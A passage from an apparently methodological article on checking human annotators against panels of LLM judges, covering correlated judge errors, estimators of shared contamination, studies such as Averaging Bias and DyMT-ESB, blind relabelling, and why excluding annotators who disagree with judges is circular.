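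Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number, but so would adding a judge that guessed at random, because its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the others even though they contributed nothing. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one experiment they reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing comparisons where the judges most swayed by answer order already backed the wrong answer. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, yet the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

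### What a unanimous panel proves

Correlated errors make it more likely that all the judges will score lower against one annotator by chance. If A and B label equally well, the probability that nine independent judges would all score lower against B than against A is (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%. If the judges' scores are roughly normal and correlate at 0.391, the probability is about 7%.

The permutation test described earlier accounts for this, but a test that counts every verdict separately does not. On one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons. A test that treated each vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that treated each comparison as one observation found one in 52%.

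More items would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove a mistake that all the judges share. As in the earlier example of the short answers, an annotator who follows the rules can look biased because the judges and the other annotator make the same mistake. If that mistake affected 5% of a shared set, every judge would score 5 points lower against the annotator who was right than against the other. That drop is almost as large as the one B's real bias caused in the first invented example. If the items were divided between the annotators, the one who was right could look biased just from receiving more of the items that the judges get wrong.

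Unanimous verdicts on single items are also weaker evidence than they look. Kohli's judges all gave the same label on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Suppose those 319 pairs are labeled by an annotator who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the judges'. This annotator would wrongly contradict the judges on about 29 pairs and rightly contradict them on about 26, so the judges would be right in only about half of the disagreements. With an annotator who is right 70% of the time, the judges would be right in about four in five.

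### When the human labels share the judges' errors

A reference label is contaminated if its errors are related to an error that the judges share. In the example of the short answers, B's labels were contaminated and A's were not. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to estimate contamination without assuming that any of the human labels are clean. The method supposes that scores arise as follows:

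judge's score = *t* + *c* + the judge's own error,

annotator's score = *t* + *b* × *c* + the annotator's own error.

Here *t* is the item's true quality, *c* is the error that all the judges share, and *b* is the extent to which the annotator shares it. A clean annotator has *b* = 0.

Nobody can observe *t* or *c*, but the covariances between scores reveal how much each of them varies. Let *K* be the covariance between two judges, *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances between the judges' average and each of two annotators, and *P* the covariance between the annotators. The variance of true quality is then

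*T* = (*K* × *P* − *M*₁ × *M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂).

The variance of the shared error is *K* − *T*, and each annotator's *b* is (*M* − *T*) / (*K* − *T*).

Suppose *K* is 1.5, the judges' covariance is 1.3 with A and 1.0 with B, and *P* is 1.0. The formula gives *T* = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which makes *b* 0.6 for A and zero for B. B looks like the worse annotator only because A shares much of the judges' common error, which makes them follow A more closely.

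This result depends on demanding assumptions. The method needs at least two judges and two sets of human scores for the same items. All the judges must respond equally strongly to quality and to the shared error, and their errors must have nothing else in common. The annotators' own errors must be unrelated as well, which rules out a bias that the annotators share with each other but not with the judges. The formula also fails when an annotator shares the judges' error completely, as B did with the short answers, because the denominator becomes zero.

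Other restrictions rule out most of the projects described so far. If the judges and the annotators all choose from a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5 or pass and fail, the data can't determine the contamination, however many annotators there are. Sunkavalli gives an example in which contaminations of 0.30 and 0.80 (expressed as correlations) fit the same data. Sunkavalli also advises against using the estimator on judges that share a prompt template, since the template could cause a common error that the method can't separate out.

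The estimates are good in simulations that meet the method's assumptions, but real scores have not met them so far. Sunkavalli provides a preliminary test of whether the judges respond alike, and both real panels in the paper failed it, one of three human raters and one of six language models. For the six models, Sunkavalli constructed reference scores with known contaminations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applied despite the failed test, the method estimated 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. For now, the method can't settle who is right when judges and an annotator disagree.

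### A bias that judges helped to find

A more direct approach is to have people relabel some of the items. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) combined relabeling with automated judges to study labels on summaries. Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if the source text supports every sentence in it. But most benchmarks have just one human label for the whole summary. Zhang et al. suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

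Five open-weight models judged each sentence separately, and each summary was scored by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence verdicts. The minimum follows the rule, because a single unsupported sentence reduces it to 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unsupported sentence in three scores 0.67. If annotators follow the rule and the judges are accurate enough, the human labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

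On two of the four benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the human labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the correlation with the mean was stronger for three of the five judges.

The judges' own errors could produce this pattern. A judge that is wrong on 10% of sentences will pass all four sentences of a fully supported summary only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). One false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.75. *Averaging Bias* therefore calculates, for each benchmark, the highest per-sentence error rate at which the inference still holds. The limit is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, any judge that does better than guessing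 suffices.

To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled all 492 sentences in 100 randomly chosen summaries, without seeing the judges' verdicts or the benchmarks' labels. Every judge's error rate was below the limit. On AggreFact-Other, though, the annotator marked 54% of the sentences as unclear or as fragments, which left only 28. The weakest judge was wrong on 8 of these (28.6%). The paper's interval for this rate is below the limit of 32.2%, but treating the 28 sentences as independent gives a 95% interval from about 15% to 47%.

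The proof also assumes that supported and unsupported sentences are mixed at random within summaries, and that a judge's errors on different sentences are independent. AggreFact-Other seems to violate the first assumption, since only 4% of the sampled summaries contained both kinds of sentence according to the annotator. When a summary's sentences are all supported or all unsupported, the true minimum and the true mean are the same. The mean of a judge's verdicts will then usually correlate better than their minimum with the labels, even those of an annotator who follows the rule strictly, because averaging cancels some of the judge's errors. The HaluEval result is more convincing because it rests on 20,000 summaries, and 40% of those sampled contained both kinds of sentence.

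In a separate manual check, an annotator reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labelled faithful but that contained a sentence flagged by all five judges. The annotator relabelled only those sentences and found 61 of 78 (78%) unsupported, including 24 of 27 from HaluEval. The human labels therefore do contain mistakes of the suspected kind. The 78% may be somewhat too high, because the annotator had only flagged sentences to label and could infer that the judges had objected to each one.

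*Averaging Bias* tests the labels of a whole dataset, not those of one annotator. Its correlations could arise because a few annotators always average or because many sometimes do. A researcher with the original records could calculate both correlations for each annotator, but would need many summaries per annotator. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09 on the 1,017 summaries of AggreFact-CNN, and the margin would be nearly 0.3 with 100 summaries.

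The design is still useful for investigating one annotator. The judges answered a narrower question than the annotators did, and the written rule determined how to combine the judges' answers. The result also pointed to a particular mistake, which a person could look for in the text.

### Showing annotators the judge's reasons

Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had annotators reconsider their disagreements with a judge in *DyMT-ESB*, a test of whether chatbots endorse social stereotypes during a conversation. Three of the paper's authors independently labelled 125 replies as biased or not biased, and their majority label matched that of the judge, GPT-4o mini, 79% of the time. Each annotator then returned to the replies on which they had disagreed with the judge, read its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Counting acceptance as agreement raised the figure to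 97%.

The change from 79% to 97% means that the annotators came to accept the judge's label on about 22 of 26 disputed replies. This does not show that their first labels were wrong on those 22, because calling a label acceptable is a weaker claim than calling it correct, and both labels may be acceptable for a borderline reply. The annotators had also read an explanation only for the judge's label, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

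The annotators revisited only the replies on which they disagreed with the judge, so agreement could rise but not fall. If they and the judge had made the same mistake on some of the other 99 replies, the second round could not have revealed it.

Agreement among the annotators themselves also rose, from 0.35 to 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters). This rise may not reflect better labelling, because reading the same explanations would bring annotators closer together even if the explanations were wrong. Hida and colleagues use the second round to describe ambiguous cases and say that it is not an independent measure of agreement.

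A control would show how much the explanations influenced the annotators. For a random half of the disputed replies, the annotators could read explanations for the label that the judge had not chosen. If they accepted these about as often as explanations for the judge's label, their acceptance would be weak evidence of which label was correct.

### Blind relabelling

Approving an existing label is weak evidence even when the reviewer sees no explanation. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding when a label needs further checks, shows why. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. Five approvals would multiply the odds that a label is correct by 3⁵, or 243. But if the label is wrong because of a bias the reviewers share, they may approve it 90% of the time too, in which case the five approvals don't change the odds. A new label can distinguish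 such a wrong label from a correct one, as long as the person giving it is more likely to choose the old label when it is correct than when it is wrong.

The relabelling should therefore go to someone who took no part in the original work and who sees neither the annotator's label nor the judges' verdicts. The new annotator needs the written rules and a way to mark cases the rules don't settle. Asking for a short reason helps distinguish a slip from a different reading of the rules. Two or three new annotators working separately would be better still, because if they disagree on the disputed items, the rules are probably unclear.

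The new annotator should also receive a random sample of the items on which the original annotator and the judges agreed, shuffled in with the disputed ones. Otherwise, it would be obvious that every item was disputed. In medical testing, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* warns that establishing the truth for only some patients can bias the measured accuracy of a test. It gives the example of "discrepant testing", in which laboratories run a further test only on samples where a new test and the reference test disagree.

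The size of the bias is easy to calculate in an invented example. B labelled 1,000 answers as pass or fail, and the majority of the judges disagreed with B on 200 of them. A new annotator relabels 100 disputed answers and 100 undisputed ones. On the disputed answers, the new label matches the judges' 60 times and B's 40 times. On the undisputed answers, it contradicts both 5 times. If the new labels are correct, scaling up the samples gives:

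| | Disputed (200) | Undisputed (800) | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is wrong | 120 | 40 | 84% |
| The judges' majority is wrong | 80 | 40 | 88% |

If the researcher had relabelled only the disputed answers and assumed that the rest were correct, B would have appeared 88% accurate and the judges 92%. The difference between B and the judges is 4 points either way. The researcher needs the undisputed sample to estimate how accurate each of them is, and to compare B with other annotators, who may share more or fewer mistakes with the judges.

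The new annotator will make mistakes too, and may be stricter or more lenient than the rules require. Having them also label disputed and undisputed items from annotator A's set helps check for this. If the new annotator overturns A's failing labels as often as B's, B isn't unusually strict, although A and B may still be applying the rules correctly. If A and B labeled the same items, each new label can be compared with both of theirs, and the items on which they disagree are the most useful.

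### What to do with a flagged annotator

The right response depends on what the second labels show. If B misapplied a clear rule, someone should relabel the affected items, and the project should keep B's original labels so that others can repeat the comparison. In the short-answer example, the annotator who failed the very short answers made no other mistake, so relabelling only those answers would be enough.

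If B followed a reading that the rules allow, the rules need clarifying. All the annotators should then relabel the affected items, because the others may have been just as unsure and happened to choose the reading that matches the judges' labels. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague set of rules, agreement among their three students more than doubled, which suggests that this approach can work well.

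If the difference is a matter of opinion, or the second labels don't resolve it, an evaluation should report results separately for each annotator so that readers can see whether the judges' ranking depends on B. Merging the labels would hide this dependence, and excluding B would treat one side of a legitimate disagreement as correct.

Excluding an annotator makes sense when their labels are mostly noise, for instance because they clicked through without reading. Repeating some items unannounced or including items with an obvious answer can reveal this. Disagreement with other annotators is a weaker reason to exclude someone.

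In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people and six automated judges compared the same 120 pairs of answers. One person agreed less with the other five (0.49) than those five agreed with one another (0.56), so the researchers left that person out of the main human reference.

The decision to remove the sixth annotator didn't depend on the judges, which is to its credit. But one of six annotators has to agree least with the rest, and a gap of 0.07 on 120 pairs is small. Removing that person also raises the average agreement of those who remain, whether or not the labels were bad. Even among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer, so the annotators evidently differed on how much better an answer had to be before they preferred it. The researchers never asked the volunteers for their reasons,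 so the sixth may have been careless or may have used a different threshold.

Casu and colleagues checked part of their results with all six annotators. On pairs where both the judge and the annotator chose an answer, DiffusionGemma came first with both five and six annotators, but the order in the middle of the ranking changed. Their conclusion about the best judge is thus safer than any about the middle places. But these figures leave out ties, where most of the disagreement lay. It would be useful to see the main accuracy scores for all six annotators as well.

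### Why excluding annotators for disagreeing with judges is circular

It is much worse to exclude an annotator because the judges disagree with them and then validate those judges on the remaining labels. The judges' accuracy rises because the researcher has removed the labels that counted against them.

This happens even when all the annotators are equally good. In the earlier example with six annotators, 30 items each and a judge that is truly 90% accurate, the lowest of the six observed accuracies is about 83% on average. Dropping that annotator raises the judge's average accuracy on the rest to about 91.5%, although neither the judge nor the labels have improved.

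The distortion is larger when the judge and an annotator share an error. In the short-answer example, a researcher who excluded annotator A, who followed the rules, would report a perfect judge, and nothing in the remaining labels would reveal the mistake. Anyone who later used those labels to choose or train a judge would favour one that fails short answers.

Using one panel of judges to flag annotators and a different one for the final validation doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies make correlated errors. The evidence for excluding an annotator should come from people who haven't seen any judge's verdicts, and the researcher should write down the exclusion rule before looking at the judges' accuracies. Even then, it is worth reporting each judge's accuracy with and without the excluded annotator.
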